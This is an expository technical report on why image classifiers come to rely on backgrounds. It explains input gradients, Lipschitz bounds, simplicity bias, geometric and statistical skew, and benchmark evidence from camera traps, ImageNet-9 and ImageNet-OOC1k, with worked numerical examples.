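# Background reliance in image classifiers, and bounding prediction change by background sensitivity

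## Images, backgrounds and gradients: the terms needed

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "horse". Its developers fit a neural network to many labelled photographs. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so the network can learn to use grass as evidence for "cow", which makes its answers less reliable when the grass is missing.

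*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrated this with three photographs of cows and the labels a commercial tagging service gave them. For cows in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a second seaside photograph, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Newer networks also have this weakness. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 models, and every one lost accuracy as the background became less related to the object.

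A classifier that recognises cows in one place can fail to recognise them in another. This report asks why, and whether anyone can bound the size of the failure in advance from the network and the two backgrounds alone. The second question has a partial answer. The prediction can change by at most the size of the background change multiplied by the network's steepest response to background pixels between the first background and the second. This section defines the terms needed to state that limit precisely.

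### From pixels to a label

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in total. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers form a vector x. An image of two grey pixels is enough to show the arithmetic. If 0 is black and 1 is white, one such image is x = (0.6, 0.5).

A classifier is a function from this vector to a list of raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits, written z₁, z₂ and so on, and they can take any value. A formula named softmax turns them into probabilities:

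p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 3 for "cow", 1 for "horse" and 0 for "dog" give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. These add up to 1, unlike the tagging service's confidences, which reached 0.99 for "cow", "pasture" and "grass" in the same picture. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. If the picture shows a cow, the margin is 3 − 1 = 2; if it shows a horse, the margin is 1 − 3 = −2. A positive margin means a correct prediction. Some papers, including *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), instead subtract the second-highest score from the highest. That difference is never negative, so it needs a separate check that the prediction was correct.

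Training adjusts the network's internal weights in small steps that lower the average cross-entropy loss over the training images. For one image this loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class y. The probabilities above give a loss of 0.17 if the picture shows a cow and 2.17 if it shows a horse. The loss depends on the image only through the probabilities, so a network that predicts "cow" from the animal and one that predicts it from the grass have the same loss if they output the same probabilities. Ross (2018) argues in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that training supplies questions and answers but no explanations, and that many problems are ambiguous without them.

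### Object, background and domain shift

A mask M marks which pixels belong to the object. It has the same shape as the image, with 1 on object pixels and 0 on background pixels. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, use it to split an image into two parts:

x_obj = M ⊙ x and x_bg = (1 − M) ⊙ x

The sign ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If the first of the two grey pixels shows the object, then M = (1, 0), x_obj = (0.6, 0) and x_bg = (0, 0.5), and the parts add up to x. Ross uses the reverse convention, with 1 on the pixels that should not matter. x_obj still has a background, because its zeros are black pixels (or whatever colour zero stands for after preprocessing), and a network may respond to them.

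Paired images have the same label and the same object pixels but different backgrounds. For example, (0.6, 0.5) and (0.6, 1.0) differ by (0, 0.5), which lies entirely in the background. Real pairs usually have to be constructed. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses one network to predict the mask and another to fill the hole that the object leaves, then pastes objects onto the filled backgrounds of other images.

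A domain is a probability distribution over images and their labels. Training images come from the source domain, test images or images encountered in use come from the target domain, and any difference between the two distributions is a domain shift. Beery and colleagues treated each location of a camera trap, a camera triggered by heat or motion, as a domain. Locations differ in background, but also in species frequencies, weather, camera type and camera angle. The team therefore kept to one region, the American Southwest, where the same species recur. They found that the mix of classes was so similar at old and new locations that it probably does not explain the drop in accuracy at new ones.

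In a pure background shift, the backgrounds change, but the frequency of each label and the object pixels that go with it stay the same. An object shift changes the object pixels, for example when the cows are of another breed or fill less of the frame. A label shift changes how often each label appears, as when cows drop from half of all images to a tenth. Hong and colleagues assume that the relation between object pixels and labels is the same in both domains, which still allows one kind of cow to become more common than another.

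Ordinary photographs rarely give a pure background shift, as the CounterAnimal benchmark illustrates. To build it, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, sorted photographs of 45 kinds of animal by background, such as polar bears on snow or on grass. They kept the pairs of backgrounds where one CLIP model was less accurate on one (the "hard" background) than on the other (the "easy" one). CLIP models learn from images paired with text. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute the natural reading that the background caused the drop in accuracy. They suppressed image regions one at a time to find which drove a CLIP model's answers, and attributed nearly the same proportion of failures to the background in both groups, 6.23% on easy backgrounds and 7.26% on hard ones. In most errors the model confused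 similar species, such as jaguar and cheetah, and the flamingos in the two groups stood in different poses.

That sorting of errors is not conclusive, because the background can change a close decision between two spotted cats even when the cat is the most influential region. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports a simpler test that supports the same conclusion. CLIP models still did worse on the animals from the hard group when the background was replaced with grey and the image was cropped, so part of the gap must come from the animals.

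Composite images avoid most of this trouble. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted the same 100 cut-out cats onto different backgrounds. On average, 20 classifiers were about 24 percentage points less accurate over sea or grass than over plain grey. The cats cannot explain this difference because they were the same on every background. Pasting itself might change predictions, so Li also pasted objects back onto their own photographs.

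### The input gradient

Let f(x) be a single output of the network for an image x, such as the logit for "cow". The input gradient ∇f(x) gives the rate at which f(x) changes as each pixel value changes while the others stay fixed. It has the same shape as the image.

Suppose f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂², where x₁ is the object pixel and x₂ the background pixel. The gradient is (3, 8x₂), which is (3, 4) at the image (0.6, 0.5). The background gradient is the part for background pixels, (1 − M) ⊙ ∇f(x), here (0, 4). If the background pixel rises by 0.01, the output rise predicted from the gradient is 0.04, and the true rise is 0.0404. If the pixel rises by 0.5, the predicted rise is 2 but the true rise is 3, because the slope increases from 4 to 8 over that range. A gradient describes how the function changes near one image, and replacing the background usually produces an image far from the original.

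The gradient also depends on which output is differentiated. Ross warns that input gradients can be uninformatively small far from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. This happens with probabilities because, with two classes, the probability p of the correct class changes with the margin at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A tiny gradient of the probability may therefore reflect only that the classifier is confident, not that the background is irrelevant. Gradients of the logits do not include the factor p(1 − p), because logits are computed before the softmax.

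### Measuring the size of a change

A norm condenses a vector into one number for its size. Three norms recur in this subject. Here they are for the gradient (3, 4) and for a change of (0.3, 0.4) in the two pixels:

| Norm | How to compute it | Gradient (3, 4) | Change (0.3, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | 5 | 0.5 |
| L1 | sum of absolute values | 7 | 0.7 |
| Maximum | largest absolute value | 4 | 0.4 |

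To a first approximation, this change moves the output by 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5. The norm of the gradient times the norm of the change is an upper bound on that figure, provided the two norms are paired correctly. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the rule for pairing an Lp norm with an Lq norm as 1/p + 1/q = 1, which pairs L2 with L2 and L1 with the maximum norm. L2 with L2 gives 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. L1 with the maximum norm gives 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 if L1 measures the gradient, and 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 if L1 measures the change. The maximum norm paired with itself gives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, which is less than 2.5 and therefore not an upper bound.

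On full-sized images, the norms differ greatly. A change of 0.1 in every one of 150,528 values has a maximum norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of about 39 and an L1 norm of about 15,053. A reported gradient size therefore means little unless the norm is named.

### The local Lipschitz constant

The local Lipschitz constant describes a whole region of images where the gradient describes one. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, define it as the supremum, over all pairs of different images a and b in the region, of the ratio

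|f(a) − f(b)| / ‖a − b‖

The supremum is the largest value that the ratio takes or approaches. In the two-pixel example, if the object pixel is fixed at 0.6 and the background pixel ranges from 0.5 to 1, the ratio between background values s and t is 4(s + t). It is 6 for the pair 0.5 and 1, and it approaches 8 as both values approach 1, so the local Lipschitz constant is 8. This is also the largest background gradient in the region. If the object pixel may vary too, the constant in the L2 norm rises to √(3² + 8²), or about 8.54.

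Hong and colleagues use the same name for the ratio for one pair of images, which here is 6. This ratio and the supremum can differ much more than they do here. A function that rises steeply between two images and then falls back to its starting value has a ratio of 0 for that pair but a large Lipschitz constant along the path. Below, the term means the supremum.

*What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) states that the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm on convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Jordan and Dimakis state this for any open region, which is too broad. Suppose a region contains only images whose background pixel is below 0.4 or above 0.6, and a function is 0 in the lower part, 1 in the upper part, and rises only in the gap. Its gradient is zero everywhere in the region, but the ratio of output change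 to image distance for two images on either side of the gap can approach 1/0.2 = 5. The equality holds if the region is convex, as the straight path between two images is.

Many networks also have kinks, where there is no single gradient, because they use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network is linear in pieces, and the largest gradient norm over the pieces replaces the largest over all points.

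All this applies to logits and margins but not to the predicted label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a label jumps from one class to another, so no classifier with more than one possible answer is Lipschitz in the strict sense. A theorem in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) shows that a two-class classifier can have a large margin and a low loss at a point and still have a large local Lipschitz constant there. It does not show how often this happens in trained networks.

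### Why a heat map is not an input gradient

Many papers on background reliance show a coloured heat map over the photograph. The most common kind is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. It uses the gradient of the class logit with respect to a late layer's activations, not the input gradient. These activations form a stack of small grids, or feature maps, often 14 by 14. For each map, Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight. It then adds up the maps with these weights, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the image.

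Averaging the gradients over positions hides which positions affect the logit. Suppose a single feature map has two positions, both with activation 2, and the logit is three times the first activation, so the second position has no influence. The gradients are 3 and 0, their average is 1.5, and the heat map shows 1.5 × 2 = 3 at both positions. If the logit instead equals the first activation minus three times the second, the average gradient is −1 and the heat map is blank, although both positions affect the logit.

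Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found the first error in a trained network. They cut the connections through which the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows could affect the output, so the input gradient in those rows is exactly zero. On two sets of 100 test images, the L2 norm of the Grad-CAM map within that strip still averaged about 22% of the norm of the whole map. HiResCAM, a variant that keeps a separate gradient for each position, left the strip blank, but it also left blank a good deal of the image that the network did use.

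Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) caution in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that a gradient, including an input gradient, measures local sensitivity, which need not equal a region's causal contribution to the answer. The input gradient does at least measure the right quantity, the change in output per change in pixel, and its largest value over a region limits how much a larger change can alter the output. Grad-CAM gives no such limit. Hong and colleagues' theory concerns a classifier with a background gradient near zero, but their training method pushes the Grad-CAM map towards the mask, and a map that is dark over the background does not guarantee that the background gradient is small.

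## How training makes a classifier depend on the background

The training loss depends only on the probabilities a network outputs, so evidence from the background can lower it just as evidence from the object can. An example with one number for the object and one for the background is enough to calculate how much using the background first helps a classifier and later hurts it.

### A worked example with two features

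Suppose the label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the two animals are equally common. The object feature o, say a blurry measurement of the animal's shape, follows a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The background feature b, say the greenness of the ground, follows the same distribution, and o and b are independent given y.

A value o is exp(2o) times as likely for a cow as for a camel, because exp(−(o − 1)²/2) divided by exp(−(o + 1)²/2) equals exp(2o). The same calculation gives exp(2b) for the background. Since the features are independent given the label, the two factors multiply, and the logarithm of the odds in favour of "cow" is

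log-odds = 2o + 2b

The best classifier therefore adds the two features and predicts "cow" if the sum is positive. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a classifier outputs exactly these odds, so training on enough images produces this classifier. Its average loss is 0.19, compared with 0.36 for the best classifier that uses only the object. The gradient of its log-odds with respect to the background feature is 2 at every image, the same as for the object feature.

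For a cow, o + b has mean 2 and variance 2, so it is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) = 92.1%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A classifier that uses only the object is right with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%. If the backgrounds in the target domain are unrelated to the labels, half of the cows stand on sand, where b has mean −1 and o + b has mean 0. The classifier that uses o + b gets only half of those right, so its overall accuracy is the average of 92.1% and 50%, or 71.1%.

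| Backgrounds | Object plus background | Object alone |
|---|---|---|
| As in the source domain | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Unrelated to the labels | 71.1% | 84.1% |
| Reversed | 50.0% | 84.1% |

In the source domain, then, the most accurate classifier relies on the background, and no classifier that ignores it can exceed 84.1% accuracy. Removing the reliance lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points on source images and raises it by 13 on images with unrelated backgrounds. This improves overall accuracy only if more than about 38% of the images the classifier will be used on have unrelated backgrounds.

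The accuracy lost by ignoring the background depends on how clearly the object shows. In general, the best weight for each feature is 2 divided by its variance. If the object's variance drops to 0.1, the best weights are 20 for the object and 2 for the background. A classifier that uses only the object is then right 99.92% of the time, and using the background as well adds only 0.03 percentage points.

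A model can put weight on the background even when the background adds no information about the label beyond what the object provides. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study linear regression in which the labels depend only on the object, plus noise, and the background is correlated with the object. Without a penalty on the weights, the fitted model shows no reliance on the background on average. Practitioners often penalize squared weights to keep a model from fitting noise, but this penalty can make the model rely on the background. For example, if the object and background each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and their true weights are 1 and 0, a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights changes the best weights to 0.81 and 0.14. The penalty shrinks the object's weight, and a small weight on the background makes up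 part of the difference while adding little to the penalty. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest loss on new source images lies in a range where reliance on the background is positive and still rises with the penalty.

### The preference for simple features

In most photographs the animal is enough to determine the label, so the grass adds little information. Networks often use the grass anyway, and one explanation is that they tend to rely on simple features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes needs four.

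To test the preference on images, they stacked a handwritten digit on a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. Yet all four networks trained on the stacked images used only the digit, and swapping the photographs at random left their outputs essentially unchanged. In a synthetic test, networks relied on a simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time, ignoring complex features that always predicted it. Relying on the simple feature therefore lowered accuracy even in the source domain, unlike in the two-feature example.

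Whether a background is the simpler feature depends on the pictures. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where it plausibly is. Photographs of cats on grass share a smooth expanse of green, while each cat has its own intricate shape and fur.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyze how a small network comes to rely on a simple cue. The inputs are d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they agree, so neither number predicts the label alone. A third number, the cue, equals the label except in a small share λ of examples. At the start of training, the weights for the cue and for the pair both grow exponentially, but the cue has a head start of a factor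 of about √d. Once the network uses the cue to classify the typical example by a large margin, such examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and growth in the pair's weights stalls. Accuracy tends to 1 on examples that follow the cue and to 0 on the exceptions, even with as many training examples as the network would need to learn the pair without the cue.

The proof requires exceptions to become rarer as d grows. In simulations with a larger share of exceptions, the network eventually learned the pair in separate neurons but kept its neurons for the cue. In a simplified version with one neuron, the pair's weight grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.40 when one example in ten is an exception and 0.09 when one in a hundred is, so rare exceptions mostly delay learning the object rather than prevent it.

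The amount of training data also affects which rule a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as compression, which favours the rule with the smallest total number of bits. That total is the bits needed to describe the rule, plus the extra bits per label due to its imperfect predictions times the number of images. Suppose a background rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and adds 0.5 per image, while an object rule takes 5,000 and adds 0.1. The background rule has the smaller total up to 10,000 images, and the object rule does beyond that. In experiments with coloured digits, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This may also explain the networks that kept to the 95% feature, because a sample large enough to teach a complex feature on its own may still be too small to displace a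 simple one. More data can also increase reliance on the surroundings. When a complicated cue from the surroundings predicted the label better than the digit did, networks with enough data switched from the digit to that cue.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines the preference and proves it for networks with one hidden layer, without relying on hand-built features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) finds that the preference is not inevitable. Repeated rounds of training under a constraint on the weights produced networks whose middle layers held more information about the photograph half of the stacked images. On a broader image test, however, combining networks from these rounds worked no better than combining ordinary networks.

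### Geometric skew

*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which deeper networks had a stronger preference for easy features and linear models had none, yet linear classifiers still come to depend on backgrounds. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied why, using deliberately easy tasks. In these tasks, the object determines the label, a linear boundary can separate the classes using the object alone, and the background matches the label most but not all of the time. Neither missing information nor a preference for easy features can therefore explain the reliance on the background. They found two other causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

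Geometric skew comes from a bias towards small weights. When a straight boundary can separate the data, long training by gradient descent tends towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1 in favour of its class.

Suppose a classifier scores an image for "cow" as w·o + s·b, where o measures how clearly the object looks like a cow and b is +1 on grass and −1 on sand. Training finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that score every cow at least 1 and every camel at most −1. Most cows are on grass, and some of these are hard to make out, with o as low as 0.2. The few cows on sand all happen to have o of at least 1. Camels mirror the cows, with the signs of o and b reversed. A classifier that ignores the background needs w = 5, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. One that uses it needs 0.2w + s ≥ 1 on grass and w − s ≥ 1 on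 sand, and the smallest such weights are w = 1.67 and s = 0.67. Using the background reduces the sum of squares from 25 to 3.2. But a cow on sand with o = 0.2 then scores 0.33 − 0.67 ≈ −0.33, so the classifier calls it a camel, although the object term alone would have given the right answer. If the training set had included just one such cow and one equally hard camel on grass, the best weights would have been w = 5 and s = 0.

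Real images have the same geometry. On digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more images by the object alone, perhaps because larger samples contain harder cases. Few images break the background rule, so separating them by the object requires only small weights. Let r be the norm of those weights divided by the norm required for all images. With the background, the exceptions require object weights 1 + s times as large, and the total norm cannot exceed that of the classifier that ignores the background, so s is at most 1/r − 1. As r approaches 1, this bound falls to 0 and the reliance disappears.

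### Statistical skew

Statistical skew appears even when the max-margin classifier ignores the background, because gradient descent approaches that classifier very slowly. Suppose o always equals y, while b equals y in a share p of images and −y in the rest. The first training step moves the object weight w in proportion to 1, the average of y·o, and the background weight s in proportion to 2p − 1, the average of y·b. With p = 0.9, s moves 0.8 times as far as w. Later steps should reduce s relative to w, but they do so slowly because the gradients shrink along with the loss.

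With the loss exp(−y × score), s settles at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or 1.10 for p = 0.9, where the gradients from the exceptions and the majority cancel. But w keeps growing as the logarithm of training time, so the ratio s/w falls slowly, from about 0.17 after 1,000 units of time to 0.08 after a million. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that reliance decays in proportion to 1/ln t for all their easy tasks without geometric skew, and that more of it remains at any given time when p is higher.

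To isolate the effect of frequency in neural networks, they built a training set in which an added cue matched the label in half the images, then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication changes how often the cue matches the label but leaves the geometry of the data unchanged. Networks trained on the duplicated set lost more accuracy when the cue changed than networks trained on the balanced set.

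Features also differ in strength. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model in which the background matches the label in a fraction p of images. The background dominates if its strength times (2p − 1) exceeds the object's strength. These two quantities determine the first training updates to the background and object weights. If p is 95%, the background needs to be just over 1.11 times as strong as the object to dominate.

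### Where the photographs come from

All these mechanisms depend on how the photographs were collected, because that determines how often, and in how many forms, each class appears against each background. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) finds that images in several sports-related classes of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, frequently show people, and that models often infer the class from this context instead of the labelled object. *SwordBench* (2026) notes that the CounterAnimal photographs come from iNaturalist, an app on which people record animals where they find them.

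A collector can therefore weaken the reliance by photographing cows on beaches, but the difficulty of the pictures matters as well as their number. In the geometric example, the cows on sand did not help because none was hard to recognise. Even removing the link between label and surroundings may not be enough. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and a few green, with no link between tint and label. A network still lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when all test pictures were green. They attribute the loss to a less visible correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

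*Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier work in which background reliance depended more on the training data than on the training method. The method still has some influence. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that networks trained with larger learning rates rely less on background and texture, and that the benefits of larger learning rates extend to ImageNet. The evidence for reduced reliance comes from maps of pixel influence, which measure it less directly than a test with new backgrounds would.

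### Model size and pretraining

In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 ImageNet networks and found that more accurate networks extracted more information from the background, but also lost less accuracy when it was replaced with white or a texture. When the researchers covered the object with a white patch, the small ResNet-18 still named the correct class in 0.89% of images, about nine times the rate of random guessing. The most accurate network they list did so in 5.88%.

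In the two-feature example, if a better network halves the variance of the background feature and cuts the variance of the object feature to a quarter, accuracy from the background alone rises from 84.1% to 92.1%. However, the accuracy lost to unrelated backgrounds falls from 21 points to 10, because the classifier now gives the object feature a larger share of the weight.

The effect of model size also depends on the training objective. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds, a set of water and land birds on water or land backgrounds, and gave extra weight to the rare combinations. A small model reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%, while models large enough to fit every training image reached 57.6% at best. A large model can memorise the heavily weighted waterbirds on land and use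 the background to classify the other images, whereas a small model has to learn a rule that covers those waterbirds too. In simulations, increasing model size did not cause this harm when the groups were equally large.

Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every model size under ordinary training, without the extra weights. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested that case across several kinds of network in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* and found that larger models did not reduce worst-group accuracy and sometimes improved it. Among models pretrained on other data, larger ones consistently did better on Waterbirds. Under the compression account, this is because pretraining already supplies part of the description of the object, so the model needs fewer images to learn the object rule.

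Large-scale pretraining does not remove the reliance, however. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. The model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land. CLIPpy, a modified version trained on 12 million pairs, was less sensitive to the background, though the two models differ in design as well as in data. Agarwal and colleagues also found that background errors persist in large CLIP models, though models that divide the image into smaller patches made fewer of them. They recommend pretraining data that shows objects outside their usual surroundings.

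## What happens to accuracy when the background changes

In the two-feature example, the classifier's accuracy falls by 21 percentage points when backgrounds are unrelated to the labels. The drop is harder to measure for a real network. Researchers can test the network on photographs from new places, but these usually differ in more than their backgrounds. They can also paste objects onto new backgrounds, but the resulting images carry traces of the editing.

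### Camera traps in new places

A camera trap photographs the same scene for months, so a network trained on its images can learn the scene along with the animals. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 cameras to measure how much accuracy falls when the scene changes. They trained a network on images from 10 cameras, then tested it on other images from those cameras and on images from 9 new ones. For the original 10 cameras, they trained on even days and tested on odd days, because splitting the images at a single date would have added seasonal differences in plants and species between the training and test sets.

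| Input to the network | Error at familiar cameras | Error at new cameras | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Crop around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

Cropping removes most of the background and halves the increase in error, as expected if the background matters. But a crop also enlarges the animal, which makes every image easier, and a rectangular crop still contains some background. Even on crops, the error more than doubled at new cameras. The 22-point increase comes from the whole change of location, including light, viewing angles and camera type, and nobody knows how much of it is due to the background.

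Later camera-trap studies have the same difficulty. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a study of Canadian park images in which the best of six networks fell from 95.6% accuracy at its training locations to 68.7% at new ones. *WildIng* (2026) compares African savanna with the American Southwest, so habitat, species and cameras all change together. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of night-time images from Japan, improves on this by separating changes of region, camera placement, imaging mode and illumination, but moving a camera still changes both the background and the view of the animal.

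Ten thousand photographs from one new camera contain only one new background, so an experimenter who estimates uncertainty by resampling single images will be too confident about how a model performs in places absent from its training data. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) instead resamples whole camera sites to calculate the uncertainty of its accuracy figures.

### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9

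In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and fish, to make a dataset called ImageNet-9. They used an algorithm to cut out each object, then made several versions of every test image. Some show the object on black or on a background from another photograph. Others show only the background, with the object blacked out or covered by a repeated strip of its surroundings.

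The table gives the accuracy of two networks with the ResNet-50 design. One was trained on all of ImageNet, the other only on ImageNet photographs of the nine classes.

| Test image | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited photograph | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
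| Background only, object covered by a strip | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The ImageNet-trained network's accuracy is 20 points lower on random backgrounds than on the unedited photographs. Some of this drop comes from cutting and pasting, which leaves rough edges and scraps of the original scene. Accuracy already falls 14 points on images with same-class backgrounds, which have the same flaws. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure reliance as accuracy on same-class backgrounds minus accuracy on random ones, which here is 6 points. This gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across five networks trained on ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points across five trained on the nine classes.

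The control may remove part of the effect of changing the background. The classes are broad, so a penguin pasted among branches counts as a bird on a bird background, and the subtraction removes any drop in accuracy caused by that mismatch.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained networks depend less on backgrounds, but the table only partly supports this. The two ResNet-50s are almost equally accurate on random backgrounds. The ImageNet-trained one has the smaller gap because it is less accurate on same-class backgrounds, so it gains less from a helpful background but is no better with an unhelpful one. The team looked for the reason but did not find it. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more images of the nine classes hardly changed it. Training on randomised backgrounds, a remedy discussed later, nearly closed it.

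For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues also found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. This figure reflects the worst case for each object, so trying more backgrounds can raise it but never lower it. Individual backgrounds varied widely in their effect. The most effective insect background made a network predict "insect" for 52% of objects that were not insects, but most insect backgrounds did so far less often.

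They also report that a network needed the background to classify 35% of the photographs. They counted photographs whose original version the network classified correctly but which it got wrong when the object was pasted onto a random background. This count has no same-class control, so it includes errors caused by the pasting. It also includes objects that the network might have recognised on plain grey but not on a background that suggested another class. I am therefore inclined to read 35% as an upper estimate.

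### From matching to mismatched backgrounds

ImageNet-9 distinguishes only between matching and random backgrounds. Bersch and colleagues built ImageNet-OOC1k to measure the effect of backgrounds between these two extremes. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with an inpainting network under human supervision, and collected 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes. For the main experiment, they pasted objects onto 260 of the backgrounds, which gave 953,862 images.

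To grade the mismatch, they needed a distance between the object's class and the class of the photograph that supplied the background. They took it from the last layer of trained classifiers. This layer holds one list of weights per class, u, and computes the logit of a class by multiplying u with the network's final description of the image, number by number, and adding up. The distance between classes i and j is one minus the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors:

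D = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, so D = 0.04. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so D = 1. Bersch and colleagues standardised these distances for each of ten networks, averaged them, and ranked the object classes for each background from nearest to farthest.

Across the 35 models, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points from the nearest 25 ranks to the farthest 25, with a mean of 14.5. A straight line fitted through all the images falls by about 0.93 points per 100 ranks, or 9 points over the whole range, so accuracy must drop faster near the ends of the range than in the middle.

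Some of this fall comes from the objects. It shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9 after Bersch and colleagues adjusted for position, size, and the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out. Sharper edges around mismatched objects did not explain the remaining 9.9 points, because adding edge measurements barely changed the slope in a separate sample of 30,000 images.

The distance was derived from classifiers, but it also predicted errors in models that had not helped define it. Eight of the 35 models had helped define it, and their accuracy fell by 15.4 points on average. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points for models from unrelated families, and by 12.0 points when the distance was built from three other networks. With distances based on how similar the photographs of two classes look, or on the classes' positions in the WordNet dictionary, accuracy first fell and then rose again.

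A simplified calculation suggests why the classifier's own geometry works best. Suppose all weight vectors have length 1, and the background adds c times its own class's weight vector to the description of the image. If D is the cosine distance between the weight vectors of the object's class and the background's class, the background's logit rises by c and the object's by c(1 − D), so the object's lead shrinks by cD. With c = 2, it shrinks by 0.08 at a distance of 0.04 and by 2 at a distance of 1. Real networks are more complicated, and the calculation ignores all other classes. But it shows that the "semantic" distance measures how a classifier separates classes, which need not match what people find incongruous.

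Contrary to the average trend, accuracy tended to rise with distance on 76 of the 260 backgrounds. These exceptions were more often roads, rooms and other human surroundings, while natural scenes mostly followed the average trend. Natural scenes may create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, but Bersch and colleagues do not settle on an explanation.

They also tested objects and backgrounds separately. Six representative models were about 12 to 16 points less accurate on objects placed on black, white or noise than on the original photographs, though this drop includes any effect of damage from cutting the objects out. Models shown only the background chose the right class 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, nearly nine times the rate expected by chance. Other wrong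 answers, such as "seashore" for a coast, described the scene correctly. A composite of a television on a beach has only one accepted label, so "seashore" would also count as an error for that image.

### Objects that a network finds and then loses

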